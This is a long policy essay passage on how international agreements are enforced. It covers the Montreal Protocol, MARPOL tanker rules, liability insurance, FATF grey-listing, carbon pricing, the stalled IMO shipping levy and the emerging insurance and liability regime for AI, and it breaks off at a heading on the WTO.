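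The fund also helps enforcement, because a government that receives money every few years can lose it. This works only while donors keep paying. In November 2026 the parties agreed a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that the protocol's own technical panel had estimated that countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, so the parties agreed little more than half of the lower figure. Most developing countries must make their first actual cut in HFCs, of 10 per cent, in 2029, so the budget is shrinking as their obligations begin to cost more.

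### What happens to a party that breaks the rules

The non-compliance procedure, which the parties adopted in its full form in 1992, starts when another party, the secretariat or the country in difficulty reports a problem. Self-reporting is an unusual option, but it makes sense because a country that comes forward early can ask for help. A committee of ten parties, two from each region, examines the case and usually agrees a timetable with the country. All the parties then decide whether to offer aid, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals as a member.

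In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. They supported giving Russia financial help on condition that it report its data and restrict its exports of the chemicals to neighbouring former Soviet states. Russia objected to the export limits but needed the money. Foreign donors paid to close its remaining CFC plants, which stopped production at the end of 2000, nearly five years late.

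The managerial school can fairly cite this case as support, since Russia's main problem was a collapsing economy and aid contributed most to the outcome. But the aid had conditions, and the threat to Russian exports was real. It is hard to say whether the aid or the threat would have been enough alone.

### How scientists caught the CFC-11 breach

The most serious known breach of the protocol was discovered outside this procedure. Production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, should have ended worldwide in 2010. Scientists can check this without visiting factories by measuring the gas in the atmosphere. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5,000 units of a gas and natural processes destroy 2 per cent, or 100 units, each year. If the total falls by only 40 units in a year, somebody must have released 60.

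In 2018 scientists led by a team at NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. Old foam and fridges still leak the gas, but these leaks should slowly shrink. The scientists calculated that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, and suspected new production in eastern Asia.

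Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, narrowed the search by contacting Chinese foam makers, several of whom admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Monitoring stations on islands in South Korea and Japan also recorded bursts of the gas when the wind blew from China. In 2019 an international team traced between 40 and 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

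The Chinese government, which had earlier accepted money from the fund to close its CFC industry, stepped up inspections, destroyed illegal production equipment and prosecuted some of those responsible. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase. The parties never formally ruled that China had broken the treaty. Exposure and the risk of losing reputation and influence within the protocol seem to have been enough to make China act, perhaps because the production was the work of private firms and not part of a state programme.

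The discovery still took about six years. In the earlier detection example, the largest temptation to cheat that an agreement can survive falls by more than half when detection takes six years instead of three. Tracing the source also depended on having stations downwind. In November 2026 the parties discussed building more stations in poorly covered regions, mainly in the global South, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on the terms for host countries.

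Another discrepancy, still unexplained, involves HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the coolant HCFC-22. Atmospheric measurements imply larger emissions than countries report. At the same meeting, the parties encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis. This is a mild response to a gap that, as with CFC-11, may mean somebody is breaking the rules.

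### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol restricts, and the 2022 scientific assessment found the ozone layer on course to recover. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a slightly later estimate of the 2070s for Antarctica. The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

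The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence either way. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, and WMO (2026) puts its maximum amount of missing ozone at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. A NASA scientist quoted by ABC Audio said the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-destroying chemical as at the peak in 2000.

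An exemption in the protocol is also slowing the recovery. The drafters left out chemicals that factories use up as raw materials, or feedstocks, for other products. They assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape and that such use would decline. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes. These figures imply emissions about nineteen times as high as if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 per cent had escaped. The researchers estimate that these emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

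The parties could close much of this gap by amending the treaty. The faster adjustment rule may not be enough, because it covers only the subjects its drafters specified, and the exemption is part of the protocol's definition of production.

### Which parts of the ozone success can others copy?

The most familiar explanation for the Montreal Protocol is the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. British scientists announced it in May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, and it made the danger vivid to the public. Its effect on the Montreal text is less clear, because scientists had not yet established what caused the hole. The aircraft measurements that firmly linked it to chlorine came out about two weeks after the protocol opened for signature. The discovery therefore better explains why governments that agreed to halve CFCs in 1987 agreed to phase them out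 in 1990, though other regimes cannot count on a similar event.

Another explanation is that the leading chemical companies expected to profit. American firms had worked on substitutes since the 1970s, when the United States banned most CFC spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. But the firms had slowed their research in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when limits looked probable. The prospect of limits therefore encouraged firms to develop substitutes, which in turn made limits easier to adopt. Negotiators of other treaties can copy part of this by announcing limits that tighten on a known schedule, although they cannot guarantee that a substitute exists.

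American trade threats also mattered. In 1987 members of Congress proposed restricting imports from countries that did not control CFCs. Foreign exporters preferred a common treaty to American rules they had no part in writing. Governments similarly chose common aviation audits over American judgements. Only a government that has a very large market and cares about the problem can make such a threat.

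Tessnow-von Wysocki and Le Billon (2019), who studied the ozone regime for lessons on plastic pollution, argue that the Montreal Protocol's design, which combined flexible targets, incentives and deterrence, was necessary for its success. One successful treaty is not enough to establish that, because the ozone hole, the substitute chemicals and the threats were all present at the same time.

The Kigali Amendment is a rough test of whether the Montreal Protocol's design and commercial interest in substitutes are enough to get countries to join. HFCs cause no ozone hole, the amendment's trade ban is still years away, and the 2016 agreement did not depend on an American threat to cut off imports. Even so, 175 parties have joined. The Ozone Secretariat reports that almost all of them have met their first targets and that world production of HFCs peaked in 2023.

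This result is encouraging but limited so far. Most developing countries have only had to freeze their HFC use since 2024, and at a generous level. Their allowance is based on what they used from 2020 to 2022, plus part of their old HCFC allowance. A country that used more HFCs in those years earned a larger allowance, which might be one reason why use in developing countries peaked soon afterwards.

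The adjustment rule and the fund are probably the easiest parts to copy, since governments can write both into almost any treaty if they are willing to pay. The trade ban suits only dangers that depend on goods crossing borders, and few other environmental agreements have one.

### Two rules for the same tankers

Oil pollution from ships offers a clearer comparison, because two rules applied to the same industry at the same time. After delivering their cargo, tankers used to fill some of their empty tanks with seawater to stay stable on the way back. They washed other tanks with seawater, then pumped the oily mixture into the sea before reaching port. Mitchell (1995) estimates in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* that the oil clinging to the tanks was about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons a voyage for an average tanker.

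Governments first tried to limit how much oil captains could discharge at sea. A 1954 treaty restricted oily discharges near coasts, and amendments agreed in 1969 limited a tanker's total discharge on a voyage to one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity. By Mitchell's figure of 0.4 per cent, or one part in 250, a captain who washed the tanks into the sea would release sixty times the permitted amount. Captains could comply by letting the oil separate from the water and keeping it on board, but this took time and care, and many ignored the limit.

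The equipment rules of the 1970s required large new tankers to have separate tanks that carry only ballast water, so the water never touches oil. Many tankers also had to install systems that wash cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, which leaves less residue. By 1991, well over 90% of large tankers had the required equipment.

Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist, compared the two rules in *Regime design matters* (1994) and found much higher compliance with the equipment rule. Both rules gave shipping companies strong economic reasons to cheat and covered the same countries in the same period, so he attributed the difference to the rules' design. Comparing rules that covered the same countries also avoids much of the selection problem.

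The equipment rule had a stronger sponsor than the discharge limits, but that doesn't explain why owners obeyed it so much better. In *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993), Mitchell describes how leadership passed from Britain, which had moderate power and commitment, to the United States, which had much more of both. American power helped to get the equipment rule adopted, but the discharge limits were still in force after the Americans took the lead, and crews continued to break them.

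Self-interest explains only part of the difference. Washing tanks with crude oil recovers cargo owners can sell, so some owners had a reason to install the equipment anyway. But owners also built separate ballast tanks, which cost money and take up space that could hold cargo.

### Why a tank is easier to check than a discharge

A captain can pump out oil at night, hundreds of miles from land. To prove a breach, someone has to spot the slick, estimate how much oil it contains and link it to one ship. If dumping saves £5,000 a voyage and investigators trace one discharge in 200, the fine must exceed £1 million to make dumping unprofitable. Courts rarely imposed fines close to that size.

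A tanker built without the required ballast tanks lacks them for its whole life, so any inspection can reveal the violation. If ports inspect one visit in four at random, a tanker that makes twenty visits a year has about a 0.3 per cent chance (0.75^20) of escaping inspection all year. To cheat, an owner also needs a shipyard to build the tanker without the tanks, a surveyor to certify it, and an insurer to cover it. Tanker owners must carry insurance against oil spills, so they can't easily avoid outside scrutiny.

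The two rules differed in timing as well as in the size of their penalties. A fine for dumping punishes pollution that has already happened, while a check on a ship's design can stop the ship before it sails. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) argues that the successful rules coerced compliance by preventing most violations.

### What gives port inspections their force

Under the older rules, a government that suspected a foreign ship of polluting the high seas usually had to send its evidence to the flag state, the country where the owner had registered the ship. Many flag states competed for ship registrations by offering low fees and light regulation, so they had little reason to prosecute.

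A government has far more power over a foreign ship in its own harbour than at sea. Governments use that power to enforce MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, adopted in 1973 and revised in 1978. An inspector boards the ship and asks for the certificate showing that it meets the equipment rules. If the certificate is valid and nothing looks wrong, the check normally ends there. If there are clear grounds for doubt, the inspector examines the ship itself. If the inspector finds a serious defect, the port authorities must hold the ship until it can sail without an unreasonable threat to the sea, or let it go to a repair yard.

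Detention penalizes a shipowner without a trial. If a tanker earns $40,000 a day, ten days of detention cost its owner $400,000 before any repairs, and customers may look for a more reliable ship. Ports don't have to agree on the size of a fine or persuade the flag state to collect it.

MARPOL also requires its members to treat ships from non-member states no more favourably than their own. Owners therefore gain little by registering a tanker in a non-member state, because the ship still has to load and unload somewhere. They could avoid a strict port, but avoiding a whole region is expensive. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed that each would inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that visited and share the results, so a tanker that failed inspection in Rotterdam was likely to be inspected in Hamburg too.

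Experts estimated that tankers released about a million tonnes of oil a year in routine operations in the early 1970s and under 200,000 in 1989. These estimates don't measure the treaty's effect exactly, because they depend partly on assumptions about how many crews followed the rules, and because ships carried less oil for part of the 1980s. The high rate at which owners installed the equipment is stronger evidence, since inspectors could see whether a ship had it.

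Equipment rules work less well when a crew can bypass the device. MARPOL requires ships to have a separator that removes most of the oil from engine-room water before the crew pumps the water out. Unlike a separate ballast tank, the separator needs the crew's cooperation on every voyage, and some crews have bypassed it with a hidden hose known as a "magic pipe". American prosecutors have caught many of these ships because crew members reported them, encouraged by a law that lets a court give an informant up to half of the fine.

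### What made the penalties possible

Both regimes became stronger when they regulated something easier to see than pollution. The Montreal Protocol controls the production and trade of chemicals, which happen at far fewer sites than the millions of fridges that leak them. The ballast rule controls the structure of a ship. Enforcement remains weaker against small releases that are hard to trace to a source, such as escaping feedstocks, HFC-23 and engine-room oil. CFC-11 was easier to deal with partly because atmospheric measurements revealed even secret production, though late.

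The treaties also restricted countries that did not join. A country that rejected the Montreal Protocol faced limits on trading the controlled chemicals, and a tanker registered in a country outside MARPOL still faced inspection in members' ports. Both restrictions were closely connected to the behaviour that members wanted to change, which made them easier to defend as safety measures than unrelated punishments would have been.

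Governments already had the power to impose these losses. Customs officers could refuse imports before the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and port authorities could detain ships before MARPOL. Governments only had to agree on when to use these powers, without creating an international police force or giving an outside body control over their territory. That probably made stricter enforcement much easier to accept. Governments have fewer ways to put this kind of pressure on a secret weapons laboratory in another country, because it doesn't send products through their customs or ships to their ports, although it may still need equipment or materials that they can refuse to supply.

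## Can putting a price on risk do what treaties cannot?

Port inspectors and customs officers can act against a breach only after someone has defined and discovered it. A price on risk applies earlier, whether or not there is a breach, and rewards anyone who reduces the danger. Governments already use such prices for oil tankers, nuclear plants, money laundering and carbon emissions, with uneven results. The recurring difficulties are that someone has to estimate the risk and that those responsible cannot pay for losses larger than their total assets.

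### How a premium changes behaviour

An insurance premium is roughly the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, plus a margin for the insurer's costs, its profit and the capital it holds for bad years. Suppose a factory has a 2 per cent chance each year of a fire that would cost £1 million. The expected loss is £20,000 a year, and an insurer might charge £26,000. If sprinklers halve the chance of a fire, the expected loss falls by £10,000. An owner who gets that £10,000 as a discount will install sprinklers that cost £6,000 a year but not ones that cost £15,000. Nobody has to write a rule about sprinklers, and the owner can look for a cheaper precaution.

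Without the discount, insurance can increase risk. An insured owner loses little in a fire, so a flat premium weakens the reason to take care, which economists call moral hazard. To set the discount, the insurer has to see which precautions the owner takes and know how much each one reduces the risk.

A price also does not limit the total amount of harm. If a government charges £50 for each tonne of a pollutant, companies that can clean up for less will do so and the rest will pay. That is reasonable when each extra tonne does about as much damage as the last. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a fixed limit is the safer choice when damage rises steeply beyond some point. Prices are also unsuitable for dangers that states will not accept in any quantity, such as the release of a biological weapon.

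### Tankers must carry insurance

In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. Two years later governments agreed a convention that makes a tanker's owner liable for oil pollution even if the owner was not at fault, with narrow exceptions such as acts of war. Owners of ships carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Member states must demand proof of insurance from every such tanker that uses their ports, wherever it is registered. A missing certificate is easy to spot, as are breaches of the rules on ballast tanks.

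In return, the owner's liability has a ceiling, set in the accounting unit of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which is worth a little under $1.50. The ceiling for the largest ships was 14 million units under the original convention. A 1992 protocol raised it to about 60 million, and a later change, adopted by tacit acceptance, raised it to about 90 million in 2003. If a spill costs more, an international fund pays, up to a total of 203 million units. States that want more protection can join a supplementary fund, which raises the total to 750 million.

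These sums can still fall far short of the damage. When the Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, the owner's insurance and the international fund together offered about €172 million. Spanish courts later put the damage at more than €1.5 billion.

The first layer of cover probably encourages care. Most owners insure through mutual clubs, whose members pay one another's claims, so a careless owner costs the others money. The clubs inspect ships and charge more to members with a bad record. The international fund encourages care much less, because companies that receive oil by sea pay into it according to the quantity they receive, whether they hire safe tankers or dangerous ones.

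Spills of more than 700 tonnes fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s. How much liability contributed is unclear, because equipment rules and navigation also improved in those decades. Some owners also avoid the system. Since Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022, a fleet of mostly old tankers has carried it between ports that allow this, with insurance that may not pay.

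### Nuclear operators pay only up to a cap

International nuclear liability rules, which date from the early 1960s, follow a similar plan. A plant's operator is liable even when it is not at fault and must have financial cover, but the law usually caps how much it owes. Only the operator is liable, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made the faulty part.

The United States has its own version, which also spreads the cost of a large accident across all reactor owners. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Every company therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry founded its own inspectorate, whose grades affect what owners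 pay for property insurance.

A liability cap weakens the price on risk where the danger is greatest. A design that prevented only accidents with losses above the cap would earn no discount on liability cover. Critics call the cap a subsidy. Defenders answer that insurers would not have covered unlimited losses and that companies would not have built nuclear plants without the cap. Both points seem right, but the second means that the state chose to carry the largest risks because it wanted nuclear power.

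Removing the cap on liability solves only part of the problem, because the operator may still be unable to pay. Japan's law set no limit on an operator's liability, but required only 120 billion yen of cover for each site. By 2023 the government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at 23.4 trillion yen, so the required cover was about half a per cent of the cost. The state had to lend the operator money to keep it in business.

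Reform has been slow here too. In 2004, members of the Paris Convention, which covers mostly western European countries, agreed to raise an operator's minimum liability to €700 million. The change took effect in 2022.

### Lists that make finance dearer

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded by the G7 governments in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It cannot fine countries, but it publishes lists of those with weak controls, and some scholars think that investors and banks then punish the listed countries.

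FATF's current listing system dates from 2010. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) recounts that FATF's members at first could not agree even on a "white list" of countries with strong controls. In 2000 they began naming uncooperative places, and they listed 24 within about two years. By 2006 they had cleared them all, and they then suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the IMF objected.

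Countries on FATF's "grey list" have serious weaknesses and have promised to fix them by agreed dates. The blacklist is for the worst cases. It contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The article also stresses that FATF does not ask banks to run extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country.

Even so, a listing can raise costs. A small country's banks usually need accounts at large foreign banks to send and receive dollars or euros. Suppose a foreign bank earns $200,000 a year from such an account and spends $150,000 checking the payments. If a listing raises that expense to $250,000, the bank has to charge more or close the account. Local importers may then have to send payments through another bank, which takes a fee.

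The best-known estimate of the damage from grey-listing comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). It uses quarterly data for 2000 to 2017, with a final sample of 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the grey list. The effect of grey-listing is hard to isolate because a country with weak financial controls may also have a weak currency or a banking crisis, and would lose foreign money anyway. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 candidate variables to adjust for this, too many for an ordinary regression.

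They reduced the number with a technique called lasso. An ordinary regression chooses coefficients that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Lasso adds a penalty for every coefficient that isn't zero, and minimises

average squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients)

A larger λ removes more variables. Kida and Paetzold ran this selection twice, once to find variables that predict capital inflows and once to find variables that predict grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of grey-listing with an ordinary regression that included both sets of variables. The second selection guards against omitting a cause of grey-listing that also reduces capital inflows.

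They found that inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5, even though the list restricts no transactions. They measured flows against quarterly GDP, so a country producing $100 billion a year would receive about $1.9 billion less in each affected quarter. Only a quarter of the emerging economies in their data had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

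There is good reason to doubt the exact figure, because periods of grey-listing make up only 0.7 per cent of the observations and the estimate depends on how many quarters around the announcement count as affected. The main result uses three on each side, and with only one the fall shrinks to 4.8 per cent. An average is also a poor guide to any single country. IBON's *PH exits FATF grey list*, a commentary from a Philippine research group, notes that the United Arab Emirates attracted plenty of foreign investment while on the list, and that Panama gained banking relationships.

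Case-Ruchala and Nance raise a broader doubt by re-examining a study by Julia Morse, which had found that listed countries lost bank deposits and loans from abroad. Missing data had reduced Morse's sample from 47 listed countries to 10. With all 47 included, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and they found no effect on investment in shares and bonds either. But to include every country, they had to drop the economic variables Morse had adjusted for, so although their result shows that hers was fragile, it doesn't prove that listing is harmless.

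Two later studies suggest a smaller or less consistent effect. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, compared each blacklisted country with a weighted average of similar countries and found that listing lowered GDP per person in a third of the cases. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. This is at most about a third of the IMF paper's figure, although they aimed to measure only the effect of the formal listing, not earlier losses while investors watch the evaluation.

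Grey-listing probably costs many countries something, but much less than the IMF estimate of 7.6 per cent. Banks have information besides the list, since they can buy risk profiles of individual clients. Governments may still reform because they fear a larger loss, and a finance minister who reads the IMF estimate has good reason not to risk being listed.

The lists work less well as a reward. To encourage safety, a price on risk should fall when the risk does. Lagarda and Verastegui find that after a country leaves the list, inflows recover only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because closed bank accounts are expensive to reopen. In October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco after checking their reforms on site. But the last three stayed on a separate European Union list, so European banks still had to apply stricter checks to them,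 according to the Ukrainian financial news site Minfin (*FATF виключила Монако та ще три країни із «сірого списку»*, 2026).

The charge also falls on a whole country, including migrants who send money home, and only indirectly on money launderers. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results measure financial pressure, not whether crime has fallen.

### How Europe made carbon expensive

The EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, priced emissions very weakly at first. Governments capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry and issued tradable permits for each tonne, but they issued too many. The permit price fell almost to zero in 2007, and after the financial crisis and recession it fell below €5.

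The EU then tightened the market in stages. It delayed the sale of 900 million permits from 2014, and from 2019 a reserve automatically withdrew part of any large surplus. The cap now shrinks by more than 4 per cent of its original level each year, compared with 1.74 per cent before 2021. The price briefly passed €100 in 2023. By 2024, emissions from the sectors covered were about half their 2005 level, though cheaper and separately subsidised wind and solar power accounts for part of that fall.

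Voting rules made this possible. In the 1990s the EU had tried and failed to introduce a carbon tax, which needed every member's consent. The carbon market counted as environmental law, so a qualified majority could create it and later tighten it over the objections of coal-dependent members such as Poland.

A high carbon price at home can drive factories abroad. To counter this, the EU has introduced a border levy on imports such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser, which became a financial obligation in January 2026 after two years of reporting. Suppose making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and EU permits cost €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Once the levy applies in full, in 2034, the importer would owe €160 per tonne of steel. If the producer had already paid €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer would owe €100.

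The Montreal Protocol banned trade with outsiders, while the border levy charges them and lets them lower the bill by cutting emissions or pricing carbon themselves. Exporting countries have an incentive to price carbon because they can then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market. But the levy doesn't cover goods sold outside the EU, so an exporter can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

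### The shipping levy that governments keep postponing

Shipping looks like a good candidate for a worldwide price on emissions. It produces nearly 3 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, much of it on the high seas, and the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, already regulates ships' fuel and equipment. In April 2025 the IMO's members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would apply to ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 per cent of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

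The draft sets two limits on the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses, one loose and one strict, and both tighten every year. A ship that exceeds either limit must buy "remedial units", at $380 a tonne for emissions above the loose limit and $100 a tonne for emissions between the two. In 2028 the limits would be 4 and 17 per cent below a reference level for ordinary fuel. A ship that emits 10,000 tonnes at that reference level would pay $380 a tonne on 400 tonnes and $100 a tonne on another 1,300, a total of $282,000. That averages $28 a tonne, but the first 400 tonnes it cuts would save it $380 each. The money would go into a fund for cleaner ships and for developing countries.

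Governments were due to adopt a global fee on shipping emissions in October 2025. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) recounts that the United States threatened the fee's supporters with sanctions and visa restrictions, and that governments then approved a Saudi motion to wait a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49.

Opposition remained strong in 2026. In March the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, and a group of mostly oil-producing states, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, insisted on consensus and no punitive measures, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). A meeting in April and May kept the draft under consideration and created a working group. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that the group ended its November talks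 without a text, and that several delegations now argued that compulsory payments fall outside the pollution treaty the framework would amend.

Governments met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and again did not vote on adoption. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the closing session instead approved a weaker outline as the likely basis for further talks.

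| | Draft of April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Two, with figures for 2028 to 2035 | One, which later splits into two; no figures or date for the split |
| What a ship owes if it misses them | Payment for remedial units | Payment, or investment in projects to clean up shipping |
| Earliest entry into force | 2027 | 2029 |

The investment option could remove most of the price. A shipowner that owes $1 million would lose that money under the original draft, but under the outline the owner might invest it in a profitable fuel depot, own a share of the depot and collect a return. Carbon Brief notes that companies could in effect earn money by missing their targets. A delegate told the outlet that small island states would be the last to benefit, because owners would choose the projects most likely to make money.

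The original draft has not been formally withdrawn, and World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries still supported its basic design. Many of those who would pay also want a decision. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, reports that 107 shipping organisations had asked for a workable global rule, because the alternative is a different rule in each region. The EU, for example, has charged ships for carbon since 2024. The talks resume in April 2027.

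This is a setback for the idea that technical bodies can tighten rules quietly. Even under tacit acceptance, governments must first adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority. That vote was a formality when the stakes were low. But once a new rule would charge money and reduce demand for oil, opponents focused on the vote, and they needed only a simple majority to postpone it.

### When the loss is larger than the firm

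All these prices assume that the payer can pay for the harm. Suppose a company's product has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $50 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is $50 million a year, or 5 per cent of the expected cost to society.

Suppose a precaution costs $200 million a year and halves the risk. It saves society an expected $500 million, but saves the company only $25 million. A company that cares only about its own money will refuse to take the precaution, even if the law makes it liable for all the harm. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it owes.

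Compulsory insurance helps up to a point. If the company had to buy $200 billion of cover, the expected loss behind its premium would be $200 million a year, four times what it risks on its own account. The same precaution would then lower the premium by about $100 million, which is still not quite enough to justify taking it. Cover for the full $1 trillion would justify it, but insurers could not supply that much. Brokers estimate that the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had roughly $750 billion of capital in 2025, and that capital already backs policies against hurricanes, earthquakes and many other risks. Bank capital rules, which regulators tightened after 2008, address the same problem by making owners put more of their own money at risk.

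Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed using smaller accidents to make up the difference. Suppose the company has a 10 per cent chance each year of a near miss, a minor accident with the same cause as the possible catastrophe. A court could add $10 billion in punitive damages for each one. The company's expected bill would then be $1 billion a year, the full social cost, and it could afford to pay each award. The proposal is clever, but it depends on near misses happening before the disaster and on courts being able to judge how close each one came to catastrophe.

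### What AI insurers will and won't cover

Weil designed his proposal for artificial intelligence, where liability law is still unsettled. In 2020 the European Parliament called for operators of high-risk AI systems to be liable without fault and to carry compulsory insurance, with a cap of €2 million for deaths and injuries from a single system's operation. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would only have made it easier for victims to prove a claim. It included neither requirement, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

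The EU updated its general rules on defective products. They now treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective system will not have to prove negligence, but its maker does not have to carry insurance. In the United States, most claims still depend on state law and on how judges apply old doctrines to chatbots. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies worth hundreds of billions.

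Insurers began to pull back from covering AI at about the same time. Many older business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so an insurer may find it has covered chatbots without charging for them. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, which applies to any use of AI.

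Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies against losses from faulty chatbots, backed by insurers at the Lloyd's market in London. The same year, an American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combined insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. This resembles the sprinkler example, since a customer that passes the tests is less risky to insure. But the limits are typically in the tens of millions of dollars, which is enough for losses from a chatbot that promises the wrong refund but not for those from a system that disables a power grid.

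Correlated losses are one reason for the low limits. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will very rarely see more than 130. If all the customers use the same AI model and one fault affects them all, there may be no claims for decades and then 10,000 in a single year. The expected cost is the same, $100 million a year, but in the second case the insurer needs $10 billion ready at all times.

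The worst outcomes are also hard to price because nobody has a reliable probability for them. An insurer can test a customer service chatbot on 10,000 questions and count the mistakes, although it has to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model. There is no comparable record for catastrophes. Showing from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly risk is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 disaster-free years. Nuclear engineers faced the same lack of data and estimated the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. AI developers don't yet have an agreed list of parts whose failure rates they could combine.

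Expert estimates so far differ too widely to be a good basis for setting premiums. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong record gave about 2 per cent. Spread evenly over the years, these figures imply yearly risks of roughly 0.16 and 0.03 per cent. The fair premium for $1 trillion of cover, before any margin, would be about $1.6 billion on the first estimate and $280 million on the second.

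Cristian Trout, who has studied nuclear liability as a model for AI, proposes that governments act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee based on such surveys, with the experts paid in a way that rewards honest answers. Even a $280 million fee would be more than five times the expected loss that the $50 billion company in the example faces on its own. But the fee would encourage safety only if it fell when a developer took better precautions. The experts would therefore have to judge how much each precaution reduces the risk, and developers would have to give them enough access to their systems to do so.

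## Why do strengthened agreements come undone?

Premiums, inspections and penalties reduce a danger only while governments keep them. The trade dispute system, the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the climate regime all became stricter over a decade or more, and all have since lost much of what they gained. Governments mostly reversed these gains legally, often by using powers the agreements themselves gave them.

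### How the WTO lost its appeals

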